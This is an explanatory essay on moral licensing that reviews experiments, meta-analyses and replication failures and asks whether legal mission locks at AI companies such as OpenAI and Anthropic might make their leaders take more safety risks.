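# Moral licensing in organizations and in mission-bound AI companies

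## What moral licensing means, for a person and for a company

Moral licensing is the proposed tendency of people who have done something good to behave worse afterwards than they otherwise would. Social psychologists have studied it under that name since 2001, mostly in short experiments, and still disagree about how often it happens. Management researchers use the idea to explain why companies with good ethical records are sometimes involved in scandals. Two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have legally bound themselves to a public mission, and that commitment may make their leaders more willing to take risks.

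Tiefenbeck, Staake and Roth (2013), in *For better or for worse?*, followed water and electricity use in 154 apartments during a water-saving campaign. Residents who received weekly feedback on their water use cut it by 6.0% on average, but they used 5.6% more electricity than residents in the comparison group. The researchers could exclude income effects, so money saved on water does not explain the increase. The result fits moral licensing, since residents may have felt that saving water entitled them to use more electricity. However, meter readings don't reveal people's motives, and the researchers leave the exact mechanism open.

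Bouzzine and Lueg (2022), in *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct*, use the Volkswagen emissions scandal to illustrate licensing in a company, where past environmental good conduct "seemed to justify later dishonesty". On 10 September 2015 the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies with high scores for environmental and social conduct, ranked Volkswagen the leader of the car industry, according to Reuters Events. Eight days later the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of cheating on emissions tests, and by late September Volkswagen was out of the index. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in its diesel cars turned the full emissions controls on only during a test, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

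The dates don't fit that reading well. The software was in cars from the 2009 model year, so it cannot have been licensed by an honour in 2015 or by the praise in Volkswagen's own report for 2014, the year a ratings firm named it best in its industry for climate strategy. Making the case properly would require finding good deeds that came before the decision to cheat and working out what Volkswagen's managers would have done without them. Bouzzine and Lueg themselves call such cases anecdotal.

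### Licensing, consistency and cleansing

Moral licensing means that doing something good makes a person more likely to do something bad afterward. A good deed followed by a bad one is not enough to show this. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who spends the day volunteering and then drops litter. That person may always drop litter. To tell whether the volunteering made a difference, one has to know how people behave after a day of doing something morally neutral.

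A typical experiment randomly splits participants into two groups. One group does, recalls or imagines a good deed, the other does a neutral task, and then both face the same choice. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), a project that re-ran many of these experiments, uses a definition from the psychologists Elizabeth Mullen and Benoît Monin, under which licensing occurs when a good first act leads to "less positive target behavior than a neutral baseline condition". Less positive can mean more of something bad or less of something good. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) counts both extra cheating and smaller donations. For a company, a quiet cut in safety testing would count, as would an open breach of the rules.

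Moral consistency is the opposite result, in which people who have done good then behave better than the neutral group. In one experiment that Ferguson and colleagues describe, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were then more likely to sign up as donors than people who hadn't been asked to promote it. In moral cleansing, people who have done something wrong, or have just recalled doing it, behave better than the neutral group, as if to make up for it.

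The neutral group helps separate licensing from cleansing. Suppose people who recall a good deed give $4 to charity and people who recall a bad deed give $6. The gap could come from licensing, cleansing or both. If a neutral group gives $4, there was no licensing, and the whole gap comes from people giving more out of guilt. For this reason, Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) expected in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* that studies with a "bad deed" comparison would show larger effects than studies with a neutral one, but their data did not support this.

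Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010) argue in *Moral Self-Licensing* that a good deed can loosen a person's later conduct by removing the fear of feeling or appearing immoral. In their account, the deed either earns moral credits, which later bad deeds use up, or provides moral credentials, which make a doubtful act look innocent.

### Effect size and publication bias

Experiments measure conduct in dollars, minutes, points on a scale and so on. To compare them, researchers convert each result into an effect size, the difference between the two group averages measured in standard deviations. (A standard deviation says how widely individuals spread around their group's average.) Suppose the neutral group gives $10.00 on average, the group that first did a good deed gives $8.80, and the standard deviation in both is $4.00. Then

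d = (10.00 − 8.80) / 4.00 = 0.3

This ratio is called d, and g is the same ratio corrected for small samples. In the reviews of licensing, a positive number means licensing and a negative one means consistency.

An effect of 0.3 is real but modest. If donations follow a bell curve and you pick one person at random from each group, the person who did the good deed gives less about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31.

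That average may well be too high because of publication bias, since positive results are published more often than null ones. This bias inflates the average more when studies are small. The studies in that pool had about 81 participants each, or roughly 40 per group. With groups of that size, an observed difference is statistically significant by the usual test only if it is about 0.44 or more. So if the true effect is 0.3, or 0.1, the significant studies are the ones that overestimated it by chance, and an average taken mainly over those studies will be too high as well. Blanken and colleagues did find larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

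Donnelly and colleagues re-ran a random selection of the experiments online, with samples two and a half times the original size. Of the 25 findings they checked, 73% had originally shown licensing, compared with 8% in the new runs. Publication bias may not be the only reason for the drop, but the size of the drop is a reason to be cautious about any single striking licensing experiment.

### The claim about companies

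A mission lock is any legal arrangement meant to hold a company to its stated mission. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a public benefit named in its charter. A controlling nonprofit is a charity with power over a for-profit company, usually through the right to appoint and remove its directors. A benefit trust is a group of trustees who choose some or most of a company's directors and normally have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI runs its business through a public benefit corporation under a controlling nonprofit, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a benefit trust.

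The claim under examination is that a company with a mission lock takes more risk than it would without one, such as by releasing an AI model after less testing or building a more dangerous one sooner. The lock corresponds to the good deed in the experiments, and an ordinary corporate charter corresponds to the neutral task. Effron and Paul Conway concluded in a 2015 review that merely planning to do good can be enough to license, so a lock could still count even though it is partly a promise rather than a deed.

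Nobody can observe "the same company" without the lock, because it would need the same founders, staff, investors and rivals in the same year, with only the legal form changed. Suppose a mission-bound developer tests a model for four weeks before release while an ordinary competitor tests for two. If the same people would have tested for six weeks without the lock, it has made them less careful, even though they still test longer than the competitor and the lock appears to be working. Now suppose the mission-bound developer tests for only one week. Without the lock they might have tested for three days, so it may have made them more careful even though the short test looks like licensing.

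This is why bad behaviour by a mission-bound company does not by itself support the claim. Founders who think their product is dangerous also have the most reason to want a lock, and a dangerous product is risky under any legal form. A public charter gives journalists and former employees a standard to hold the company to, so its lapses attract more notice than the same lapses elsewhere. Both effects make the lock seem to cause more bad behaviour than it does. But if unusually careful founders are the ones who choose locks, their care could hide a real licensing effect.

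In a company, moral licensing affects the people rather than the company itself, because only they have a self-image to protect. Bouzzine and Lueg describe how one person's bias might spread. A leader draws moral credit from good works, whether personal or the company's, and feels free to cut corners. Employees come under pressure to go along, and others who could object hold back because they trust a company with such a good record. This is a conceptual model, and any of these steps may not happen. For example, a board might watch a charismatic founder more closely because of the charter.

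Ashforth and Lange (2016), in *Beware of organizational saints*, describe another danger of seeing oneself as good. Strong moral conviction can lead people to use harmful means. Their example is tree-spiking, a tactic attributed to the group Earth First! that is meant to save old forests from logging but can injure loggers. An AI founder who believes that the world will be safer if the right people build powerful systems first may take large risks because of that belief. But the founder would hold that belief with or without a mission lock, so those risks aren't evidence about the lock's effects.

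### What licensing is easily confused with

Hypocrisy is a gap between what people profess and what they do, and it often occurs without licensing. Merritt and colleagues cite experiments in which people wanted credit for moral intentions without making the sacrifices they required. Companies can want the same. A company that publishes a noble charter and then behaves exactly as it would have anyway is hypocritical, but no licensing has occurred. Hypocrisy is much easier to show than licensing, because it only requires comparing a company's words with its deeds, rather than its deeds with what it would have done without the charter.

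Mission drift is the gradual loss of a mission under commercial pressure. Investors want returns, a competitor releases something impressive, computing bills come due, and each compromise makes the next one easier. Conduct gets worse over the years, which from outside looks the same as moral licensing. The two explanations differ in whether the lock contributes to the decline. In mission drift, commercial pressure causes the decline and the lock is at worst too weak to stop it, so the same company without a lock would have drifted at least as far. Evidence that standards fell after the founding is therefore not enough to tell the two apart.

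Ethics-washing is closer to licensing. The company already intends to do the doubtful thing and displays virtue to cover it. Volkswagen's engineers fitted test-detecting software deliberately, not out of moral complacency, so deception with a green reputation as cover seems a serious rival to licensing as an explanation. Some scholars would treat the two as the same thing. *Moral licensing, instrumental apology and insincerity aversion* proposes that licensing rests on insincerity, so a good act used to cover up a bad one counts as licensing whichever came first.

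That definition is too wide for the question about mission locks. A founder who adopts a charter sincerely and then grows careless is a case of licensing, but one who adopts it as camouflage is not, and the two call for different remedies. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Effron and Conway also report that people who expect to need a license sometimes earn one in advance. The best evidence for telling them apart would be a record of what the founders wanted when they adopted the lock.

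Risk compensation means taking more risk because one is better protected, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. It doesn't depend on moral feeling. A developer whose board can halt a dangerous release may start more ambitious projects because it expects the board to catch mistakes. The claim about companies would then be true as stated, since the board's power did lead to more risk-taking, but moral licensing would be the wrong explanation. The overall danger might not rise if the protection is as good as the developer thinks.

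One way to distinguish moral licensing from risk compensation is to look at safeguards that everyone inside the company knows are weak. An unenforceable charter gives nobody a reason to feel protected, so risk compensation predicts little change in conduct. Moral licensing predicts that conduct can still get worse, because the charter can make the founders feel like good people.

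## Theory: when a good deed or a promise loosens conduct and when it binds

Suppose the founders of an AI company adopted a charter that puts public safety ahead of profit. A rival is about to release a new model, and a manager at the company must decide whether to release a similar one after four weeks of testing, although the test team wants six. The charter could make her more cautious, because cutting the tests short would betray it. It could also make her less cautious, if she thinks that people at a responsible company can be trusted to judge how much testing is enough. Psychologists have several theories about which reaction to expect.

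### Credits and credentials

On the moral credits account, a good deed works like a deposit in a bank. Ferguson and colleagues describe it as raising people's view of themselves above the level at which they feel comfortably moral. A bad deed can then lower that view without making them feel like bad people, though they still know the deed is wrong. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) compare this to buying carbon offsets, which cancel out emissions on paper but don't make the polluting activity any cleaner. When the credits run out, the person is morally "bankrupt", and other people may punish the next misdeed more harshly.

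According to the moral credentials account, a good deed is evidence about character. If someone later does something that could have an innocent or a guilty motive, the earlier deed makes the innocent one seem more likely, and the act stops looking wrong. Xiao and colleagues cite an observation that staff at restaurants with a dress code were more likely to turn away a Black couple who broke it after turning away a white couple for the same reason. Presumably the first refusal reassured them that they were enforcing a rule rather than discriminating.

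The credits and credentials accounts predict different behavior when the same temptation keeps returning. Suppose the manager spent last year building up the safety team, and this year she gets three requests to shorten testing, one for each new model. On the credits account, she thinks each cut is wrong but feels entitled to the first one. Each cut makes her feel a little worse about herself, and by the third request she may refuse. On the credentials account, each cut seems to her a sensible call by someone who obviously cares about safety. Approving a cut doesn't use up her credentials, so the third is as easy to approve as the first.

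To tell credits from credentials, Merritt and colleagues propose testing whether people still see the act as wrong and whether the license runs out. A company's internal messages might help with this. A manager relying on credits might write that the team will make up for the short test next time, while one relying on credentials would see nothing to make up for.

The accounts also differ on which acts a good deed can excuse. Credentials only work when the act is ambiguous, and in theory they work best when it is in the same domain as the good deed. The manager's safety record can make a short test look reasonable, but it can't make a faked test result look honest, and it is weak evidence about whether she pads her expenses. Credits could in principle offset any of these acts. Merritt and colleagues think both routes exist and can operate at the same time. There is little evidence on whether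 the domain matters. Xiao and colleagues compared credentials from the same domain with credentials from a different one and found no consistent licensing from either.

If both routes exist, credentials are the bigger worry for a company. Credits run out as people use them, but a manager who believes her judgement is sound because she works for the safe company has no reason to change her conduct.

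Ferguson and colleagues also discuss a third possibility, from van de Ven and his co-authors. On this view, people first want to do the tempting thing and then look for an excuse, and a past good deed is a convenient one. This would make a charter matter less than the other accounts suggest. Without a charter, a manager determined to beat a rival might make the same decision and tell herself that the rival's model is more dangerous or that customers need the product now.

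### Self-image and reputation

Many researchers have assumed that a good deed loosens later conduct by convincing the person who did it, rather than other people, that they are good. Merritt and colleagues cite two experiments in support. In one, licensing appeared even though the audience for the questionable act didn't know about the earlier good one. In the other, people who imagined doing something altruistic rated themselves as more compassionate and helpful, which helped explain why they then felt free to choose a luxury. This evidence isn't decisive, because people can imagine what others would think even when nobody is watching.

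Rotella and colleagues favour a reputational explanation of licensing, in which people who have proved to others that they are good expect others to be lenient with them. They suggest that a good reputation is easier to keep than to earn. A newcomer to a group may have to be conspicuously generous before anyone trusts them, but someone already known for generosity can keep that reputation by giving a moderate amount. They also doubt that people routinely reflect on their own moral character after doing something good. Their pooled data fit the reputational explanation better, since licensing was stronger when other people could see what participants did.

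The two explanations predict different things about a company. If self-image drives licensing, a founder could feel licensed by a charter that nobody outside the company had read. If reputation drives it, the people judging the doubtful act have to know about the good deed. A public charter easily meets that condition, but reputation is a poor explanation for misconduct that a company keeps secret, because there is no audience to reassure. It could still matter a little in such cases because, as Bouzzine and Lueg point out, an earlier good record may limit the damage to a leader's name if the misconduct comes out.

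Effron and Monin (2010), in *Letting people off the hook*, found that observers excused a blatant wrong only if it was in a different domain from the earlier good deeds. In the same domain, it looked hypocritical. Observers excused ambiguous acts in either case. A safety charter is therefore likely to give a company little protection from blame for openly breaking a safety rule, but much more for a debatable judgement about how much testing is enough.

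How far a good deed excuses later conduct also depends on who is judging. Merritt and colleagues describe a study in which heterosexual participants judged possible discrimination against gay people more leniently if the person responsible had done something like attending a gay rights parade. Gay participants made less allowance for such deeds. If the same holds for companies, staff and investors will give a mission-bound developer more benefit of the doubt than the people its product might harm. The manager mostly hears from staff and investors, so she could easily overestimate how acceptable her decision looks.

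### Five conditions, applied to a charter

Whether a good deed leads to licensing or to consistency may depend on the circumstances. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a review by Mullen and Monin, sorts these into five themes: construal level, progress versus commitment, identification, value reflection and ambiguity. Mullen and Monin conclude that, in general, people tend toward consistency when they think abstractly about how a good deed connects to their values. They tend toward licensing when they think concretely about what the deed has accomplished, as long as the next act doesn't blatantly threaten an identity they cherish.

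Construal level is how abstractly a person thinks about an act. Someone can think of giving blood as "helping people" or as "an hour at the clinic last Tuesday". A company's charter is mostly abstract because it sets out what the company is for, so a manager who rereads it before a release is thinking about values. The same charter becomes concrete in a presentation that lists the year's achievements, such as a new board committee, two published safety reports and a grant to outside researchers. According to the theory, rereading the charter should make the manager more careful, while seeing the presentation should make her less careful.

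The contrast between progress and commitment comes from research on motivation. Merritt and colleagues describe students who had studied hard for a test. Those led to see this as commitment to doing well wanted to study more, while those led to see it as progress were more willing to socialize. A charter can be seen either way. Adopting it is already done, and a founder can say that the company has already done more for safety than its rivals, but most of what the founders promised is still to be done. The charter should therefore loosen conduct if staff see it as progress already made, and bind them if they see it as a promise the company still has to keep.

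Leaders can influence which reading staff adopt, though perhaps not by lecturing. In a study of ten- and eleven-year-olds, children littered less if adults repeatedly told them they were tidy than if adults told them they should be. This suggests that telling staff "we are careful people" may work better than telling them "we must be careful".

Ferguson and colleagues note that self-perception theory, the idea that people infer their character from their own past behaviour, describes much the same process as the credentials account but predicts the opposite result. The manager concludes from the charter that she is a careful person. She may then reason that a careful person would run the full six weeks, or that four weeks must be enough because a careful person chose them. Neither theory really explains why she would draw one conclusion rather than the other.

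Whether a good deed loosens or binds later conduct may depend on identification, meaning how much a person cares about the goal behind the deed. In a study of Democrats that Merritt and colleagues describe, endorsing Barack Obama licensed only the participants who scored higher on a measure of prejudice, while low scorers tended toward the opposite effect. By analogy, employees who joined a company because they worry about dangerous AI should feel bound by its charter, while those who joined for the pay or the interesting work could see the charter as proof that the company is already taking care of safety. If people worried about dangerous AI make up a smaller share of hires as the company grows, the charter could bind its early employees but license many who join later.

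Value reflection concerns whether a deed shows what a person values. One sign is how much the person sacrificed, since giving up a fortune is harder to explain without conviction than signing a petition is. Effron and Conway (2015), in *When virtue leads to villainy*, conclude that licensing is most likely when people take their good behaviour as evidence that they aren't immoral, but not as evidence that morality is central to who they are. Founders who adopt a charter when their company has no revenue and no impatient investors sacrifice little, so that charter should license more than one for which they gave up control or shares.

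The credits account predicts the opposite. If good deeds offset bad ones of similar size, a bigger sacrifice should license worse conduct. The Hot or Cool Institute, a sustainability think tank, likewise describes pride in a good choice as a source of entitlement, and people are presumably proudest of their biggest sacrifices. A founder who has given up a billion dollars might feel bound for life, or might feel that nobody should question their motives again. Both reactions seem natural, and the theory doesn't settle which is more common.

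Ambiguity is the condition that fits AI companies most closely. When nobody agrees on how much testing is enough, almost any amount can be interpreted charitably, and moral credentials encourage that interpretation. A vague promise to "develop AI responsibly" leaves the same room for interpretation, while a promise to publish the results of a named test before every release leaves much less, because breaking it would be a blatant lapse in the domain the charter covers. If the theory is right, specific promises are safer than vague ones even when no court will enforce either.

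These five themes deserve only moderate confidence. Mullen and Monin report that many studies lacked a neutral comparison group (a "donut" design) and that almost no study found significant licensing under one condition and significant consistency under the other. Suppose a neutral group gives $5.00 to charity, people who think of an earlier good deed as progress give $4.60, and people who think of it as commitment give $5.40. The 80-cent gap between the last two groups may be statistically significant even if neither group differs significantly from the neutral one. That result would show that framing matters, but not whether the progress framing made people less generous or merely failed to make them more generous. Evidence of this kind therefore can't show whether a charter that employees see as progress would worsen their conduct or have no effect. Ferguson and colleagues also found that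 the pooled experiments did not match the predictions of any of the main theories.

### From the charter to the decision

The founders who adopt a charter are the first people it might license to take risks. Part of adopting it is a real deed, such as giving a nonprofit the power to dismiss them. If they later feel entitled to take a risk because of that sacrifice, that is ordinary moral licensing.

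But much of a charter concerns the future, and a founder who takes credit for that part is relying on prospective licensing, in which the good deed is only planned or promised. Jessica Cascio and Ashby Plant tested this in *Prospective moral licensing* (2015), using plans such as giving blood or helping at a fundraiser. They concluded that people "gain moral credits for actions they anticipate doing" (quoted in Pacific Standard's *Planning to Do Good Tomorrow Gives Us Permission to Be Bad Today*). Merritt and colleagues suggest that a plan might count because people think their intentions show who they are better than their behaviour does. The credit from a promise may also last unusually long. A founder who has promised to share the benefits of AI with everyone, at some point after the company succeeds, can feel good about that promise for years before anyone can say it is overdue.

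Next, staff have to identify with the charter. Most employees of a growing company join after the charter is adopted and have sacrificed nothing for it, so they can feel licensed only vicariously, by the good deeds of their group. The proposed explanation is that people incorporate the behaviour of those close to them into their self-image. If so, vicarious licensing occurs only in employees who feel close to the company, whereas Mullen and Monin's themes imply that people who care deeply about the goal will act consistently with it. The employees most at risk would then be those who are proud of their employer but not especially concerned about its cause.

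| Who decides | What they take credit for | Kind of licensing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Their own sacrifice | Ordinary |
| Founder | Their own promise | Prospective |
| Later employee | The founders' sacrifice | Vicarious |
| Later employee | The founders' promise | Vicarious and prospective |

The manager with the short test belongs in one of the last two rows, unless she has done something for safety herself. Her situation therefore differs from the standard experiment, in which the same person does the good deed and faces the temptation a few minutes later. Licensing applies more directly to a founder who still makes the release decisions.

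The charter may make a doubtful choice feel acceptable to the manager if she thinks the company has earned some leeway, or look acceptable if she thinks a company like hers wouldn't do anything reckless. For the choice to go ahead, her colleagues must also let it pass. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* cites evidence that subordinates tolerate more abuse from supervisors who have behaved morally before. A test engineer who admires the manager may likewise give her the benefit of the doubt and not take the matter to the board.

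To keep moral licensing from leading to misconduct, Bouzzine and Lueg suggest management controls, such as vetting leaders' achievements carefully, setting precise rules for how they may spend money, and reminding them that a good record can breed complacency. A fixed minimum testing period would be a similar control, because it takes the ambiguous choice away from the manager. However, Bouzzine and Lueg warn that controls can backfire if leaders visibly override them, since misconduct then becomes part of how the organization works. They also describe a cycle in which a company strengthens its ethical policies after a scandal, which repairs its reputation and gives its leaders new moral credit that they can use to justify further misconduct.

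### Restraint and license

A charter can produce some licensing and still make a company safer overall. As an illustration, suppose we could measure the risk a company takes on a single scale:

risk taken = baseline − restraint + license

The baseline is the risk the same people would take under an ordinary corporate charter. Restraint is the risk that the mission lock prevents, either because the board vetoes it or because staff want to live up to the mission. License is the extra risk that people take because the lock makes them feel or look moral. The numbers below are invented.

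In the first company, the board can block a release and sometimes does. The baseline is 10, restraint is 4 and license is 1:

10 − 4 + 1 = 7

Moral licensing raises the risk here, which would otherwise be 6. But the company is still much safer with the lock than without it, so abolishing the lock to prevent licensing would be a mistake.

The second company has an equally inspiring charter that nobody can enforce. Its staff feel just as good about themselves, but the charter holds them back very little:

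10 − 0.5 + 1 = 10.5

Now the lock makes the company slightly more dangerous. The license is the same size in both companies, so the difference comes entirely from restraint. In general, a lock raises risk only when license is larger than restraint. Even a small licensing effect could therefore matter if the lock has no force, but a lock that does restrain the company might outweigh a fairly large one.

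An outsider can see at most the total of the three terms, which may depend on each other. For example, a board that blocks a release reminds everyone that the company still has obligations under its charter, so its decision could reduce the license as well as add restraint. The formula also leaves out risk compensation, which would need a separate term.

The extra risk is not necessarily all bad, either. Merritt and colleagues note that a moral license can help people make painful but necessary decisions, such as laying off some workers to save a business. A little license would also help a manager who is so terrified of betraying the charter that they might hold back a useful medical model for months over a trivial flaw.

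## Laboratory experiments on individuals

Most experiments on moral licensing involve small misdeeds, such as stating a mildly sexist opinion, giving less to charity or taking a little more money than one has earned. Ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers tempt people into endangering strangers, so none of these experiments reproduces the choice facing a manager who wants to release an AI model after four weeks of testing instead of six. Some come closer than others, either because the misdeed is similar or because the good deed resembles a company charter.

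### Hiring after a show of fairness

The first experiments were about prejudice. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) asked 200 Princeton students to imagine running a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen. The students then rated whether the job suited one gender better, from 1 (much better for women) to 7 (much better for men), with 4 as neutral.

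Some students had first judged five statements about women as right or wrong. One group saw crude versions, such as the claim that most women are "not really smart". Another saw the same claims about "some women", which are harder to reject. A third group skipped the statements and started with the cement company. Men who saw the crude statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.6 for men who saw no statements and 4.4 for men who saw the milder ones. Among women, the three groups hardly differed. To check whether just reading sexist remarks had made the men more sexist, the researchers had another 39 men rate how ambiguous the statements were, without agreeing or disagreeing, and the effect disappeared.

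In the second study, 132 students chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant was clearly the best, a white woman or a Black man for some students and a white man for the rest. The students then considered either the cement job or a post in a small-town police force where officers told racist jokes. Those who had had the chance to pick the woman or the Black man leaned further toward hiring a man for the cement job or a white officer for the police post, averaging 4.8 compared with 4.4 for the other students.

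Picking the best applicant is weak evidence of fairness, since anyone who wanted a good employee would do it. Monin and Miller themselves called it "a molehill's worth of goodwill". If so little is enough, a founder could feel licensed by adopting a charter that required no sacrifice. However, these findings have not held up well. Xiao and colleagues repeated the second study with a much larger sample and found no effect for race and the opposite effect for gender. They also note that a replication of the first study across many laboratories found a far smaller effect than the original.

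The third study is the basis for the argument that licensing works through self-image. For some students, a second experimenter handed out the police questionnaire after they had picked an applicant, so they believed that its reader wouldn't know about their earlier choice. These students averaged 4.8, almost the same as the 4.9 for students who dealt with one experimenter throughout. Students who had picked from a list without a Black applicant averaged 4.2. But only 30 students took part, and just nine of them met the second experimenter, so the study is very limited evidence for a theory.

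The misdeed in all three studies is an opinion about an imaginary job. No real applicant was turned away, and even that would have been an injustice rather than a physical danger. But as in a decision about safety testing, a respectable excuse is available. The police chief can say he wants to avoid unrest in the ranks, just as the manager can say that four weeks is plenty. Monin and Miller also argue that credentials don't make people keener to discriminate, but only make those already inclined to do so more comfortable about it. If that's right, a charter could make managers less careful only if they already want to release early, though in a race with a rival that may be most of them.

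### Giving, polluting and stealing

In the first experiment of *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (2009), Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin asked participants to write a story about themselves using words for either good or bad traits, and then to pledge a donation to charity. The participants were nearly 50 students, according to Live Science's *Saints & Sinners Both Find Moral Balance*. Those who wrote about their good traits pledged one fifth as much as those who wrote about their bad ones. This difference combines licensing in the first group with moral cleansing in the second.

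Pledging less to charity is also much less serious than endangering someone, and the charity is no worse off than if the student had never taken part. The third experiment involved a decision more like a company's. Participants imagined managing a factory and decided how much to run pollution filters that cost the company money. Writing about their good traits made them less willing to run the filters.

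Of the founding experiments, this one most resembles a decision to cut safety testing. The company saves money, and the harm falls on people outside it who have no say. The harm is also spread so thinly that the manager never has to picture a particular victim. Similarly, a model released too early will probably hurt nobody, and if it does hurt someone, the manager won't know in advance who it will be. But the factory and its pollution were imaginary, and participants may be more careless with them than they would be with real ones. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* describes follow-ups to this work with 105, 150 and 940 participants, none of which confirmed the licensing effect.

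In *Do green products make us better people?* (2010), Nina Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong had participants shop at an online store that sold either mostly green or mostly conventional products. Those who bought green products were then less generous than those who bought conventional ones, and more likely to cheat and steal. Mazar and Zhong tested honesty with a simple visual task in which participants could earn more real money by giving wrong answers and then took their own pay from an envelope.

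Taking too much from an envelope is actual misconduct, so in one way it is better evidence than an opinion about a cement company. But only the researchers lost anything, and they lost very little. It is also plainly dishonest, whereas a manager who approves a short safety test can pass the decision off as a judgement call. Urban and co-authors, whose work Xiao and colleagues cite, later tried both close copies of the experiment and looser variations and found no increase in cheating.

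Mazar and Zhong also found that people who only looked at green products, without buying any, acted more generously than people who only looked at conventional ones. Being reminded of a good cause seemed to improve conduct, while having done something for it seemed to make conduct worse. A new employee who reads a company's charter is more like someone looking at green products, and a founder who adopted it is more like a buyer. This contrast is only suggestive, however, because the cheating result is in doubt.

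### The good record of one's group

In 2011 Maryam Kouchaki reported five studies of vicarious licensing, the kind that would affect employees who had no part in writing the charter. In one, participants who heard that their group was more moral than similar groups were more willing to describe a job as better suited to whites than to African Americans. In another, participants learned that members of their group had chosen a Hispanic applicant, and then gave a Hispanic applicant more discriminatory ratings for a different job.

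The other studies looked at why this happens. A group's good record raised participants' opinion of their own morality, and this explained the discriminatory ratings. The effect appeared when people identified strongly with the group. An experiment by Bradley-Geist and co-authors, listed by Donnelly and colleagues, suggests that two people are enough to form such a group, since participants felt licensed when a close friend had picked a minority candidate.

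Participants in Kouchaki's first study heard that their group was more moral than similar groups, much as employees do at a company that presents itself as the responsible AI developer. The good deed in this study is therefore closer to a charter than anything in the founding experiments. The bad deed is no closer to conduct at such a company, because it is still a rating on a hiring questionnaire, and a participant who rates unfairly doesn't have to face colleagues, rules or consequences.

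*Novel insights on hiring discrimination*, a doctoral dissertation, examines a situation still closer to that of a company with a charter. It tests whether people discriminate more if they work for an organization that advertises the success of its diversity policy. In three studies, successful policies improved employees' moral self-image, which led to more discrimination where the situation offered an excuse for it. The equivalent for an AI company would be a safety charter that makes staff careless about safety. But the licensing came from policies that employees saw as successful, and employees who see their company's charter as a goal it hasn't yet reached might react differently.

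In an experiment by Berger and colleagues (2020), people who earned money through an online platform with a social purpose reported less of their income for tax. This is one of the few licensing results that Donnelly and colleagues managed to reproduce. Like pollution, tax evasion harms the public rather than anyone the offender can see, but each taxpayer loses only a tiny amount of money, and nobody's life is at risk.

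### Planned and imagined good deeds

A charter is partly a promise, so it matters whether people can feel licensed by a good deed they haven't yet done. Uzma Khan and Ravi Dhar (2006) had participants imagine volunteering for community service and then choose between a luxury, such as designer jeans, and a practical item, such as a vacuum cleaner. Those who had imagined volunteering chose the luxury more often. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Giving Consumers License to Enjoy Luxury* concludes that intending to start a diet on Monday can license eating a box of chocolates today.

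In this experiment, people imagined volunteering and then chose between a luxury (jeans) and a necessity. Buying jeans hurts nobody, so the experiment tests only whether people indulge themselves. Someone who does so after a good deed may still be as careful as ever about other people's safety. Donnelly and colleagues re-ran a study with this design and did not find licensing.

*Prospective moral licensing*, by Jessica Cascio and Ashby Plant, examines racial prejudice. Pacific Standard describes one of its four studies, which involved 94 non-Black students. The researchers asked some of them whether they would give blood if there were a blood drive in the next few weeks, asked others a question with no moral content, and asked a control group nothing. All the students then rated their agreement with 20 statements about Black people, including one about not wanting them as neighbours in the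 same apartment building. The 25 students who had agreed to give blood expressed significantly more prejudice than either of the other groups.

None of these students had given blood, and they might never have to. The statements were openly racist, so a willingness to give blood couldn't make the statements look innocent. Cascio and Plant therefore concluded that the students were drawing on moral credits rather than credentials. If they are right, a promise might license even conduct that the person knows is wrong.

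One weakness of the design, however, is that the group that showed licensing includes only people who said yes. The three groups add up to 81 of the 94 students, and the other 13 presumably said no. Leaving them out undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because people who agree to requests may differ from people who don't. It's hard to say how this would affect the result. Willing blood donors might be kinder than average, which would hide some licensing, or they might just be quicker to agree with a researcher.

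The other studies measured bias in different ways. *How we use good deeds to justify immoral behaviour* (Babu, 2018) describes one in which people who expected to do something moral were more likely to pick a white candidate than a Black one as suitable for a job. All of these studies measured attitudes or hypothetical choices. Cojoc and Stoian (2014), whom Donnelly and colleagues also cite, found that people who expected to give to charity in the future cheated more in the present, which at least shows a promise affecting conduct rather than opinions.

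People can also do good because they already expect to do something dubious. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, told some participants to expect a situation in which they might look racist, such as declining to hire a Black applicant. These participants then tried harder to show that they weren't racist. Founders who expect to want to release a risky model one day could likewise be more eager to adopt a charter. Mission-bound companies might then take more risks than other companies even if their charters changed nobody's behaviour.

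### Cost and progress

Gneezy, Imas and colleagues (2012), in *Paying to Be Nice*, proposed that people are more likely to keep behaving well after a good deed if it cost them something. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary of the results, costly good deeds did lead to consistency, while costless ones led to licensing.

These results favour the view that sacrifice strengthens people's commitment over the view that a bigger sacrifice earns a bigger license. They suggest that a lock that takes real power away from founders is safer than a symbolic one, because it restrains them legally and may also make them take the mission more seriously. But the experiments involved small sacrifices and everyday decency, with nobody's safety at stake, so they don't show how a founder who gives up a fortune would react.

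Whether people see a good deed as progress or as commitment also seems to matter. When Ayelet Fishbach and Ravi Dhar (2005) led dieters to feel that they were already close to their ideal weight, the dieters were more likely to choose a chocolate bar over an apple. That choice harms at most the dieter, so the experiment is far removed from cases where people endanger strangers. Garvey and Bolton (2017), in *The Licensing Effect Revisited*, add that people who have behaved virtuously get more pleasure from a later treat.

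Other researchers found a similar pattern with moral goals. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment by Mann and Kawakami (2012) in which participants who believed they had made progress toward treating people equally sat farther away from a Black person working for the researchers. This outcome is an act toward another person rather than a questionnaire rating, though the act is only a mild slight. Susewind and Hoelzl (2014) found that a good deed led to licensing when people thought of it as progress toward a moral value, but to consistent behavior when they thought of it as commitment to one.

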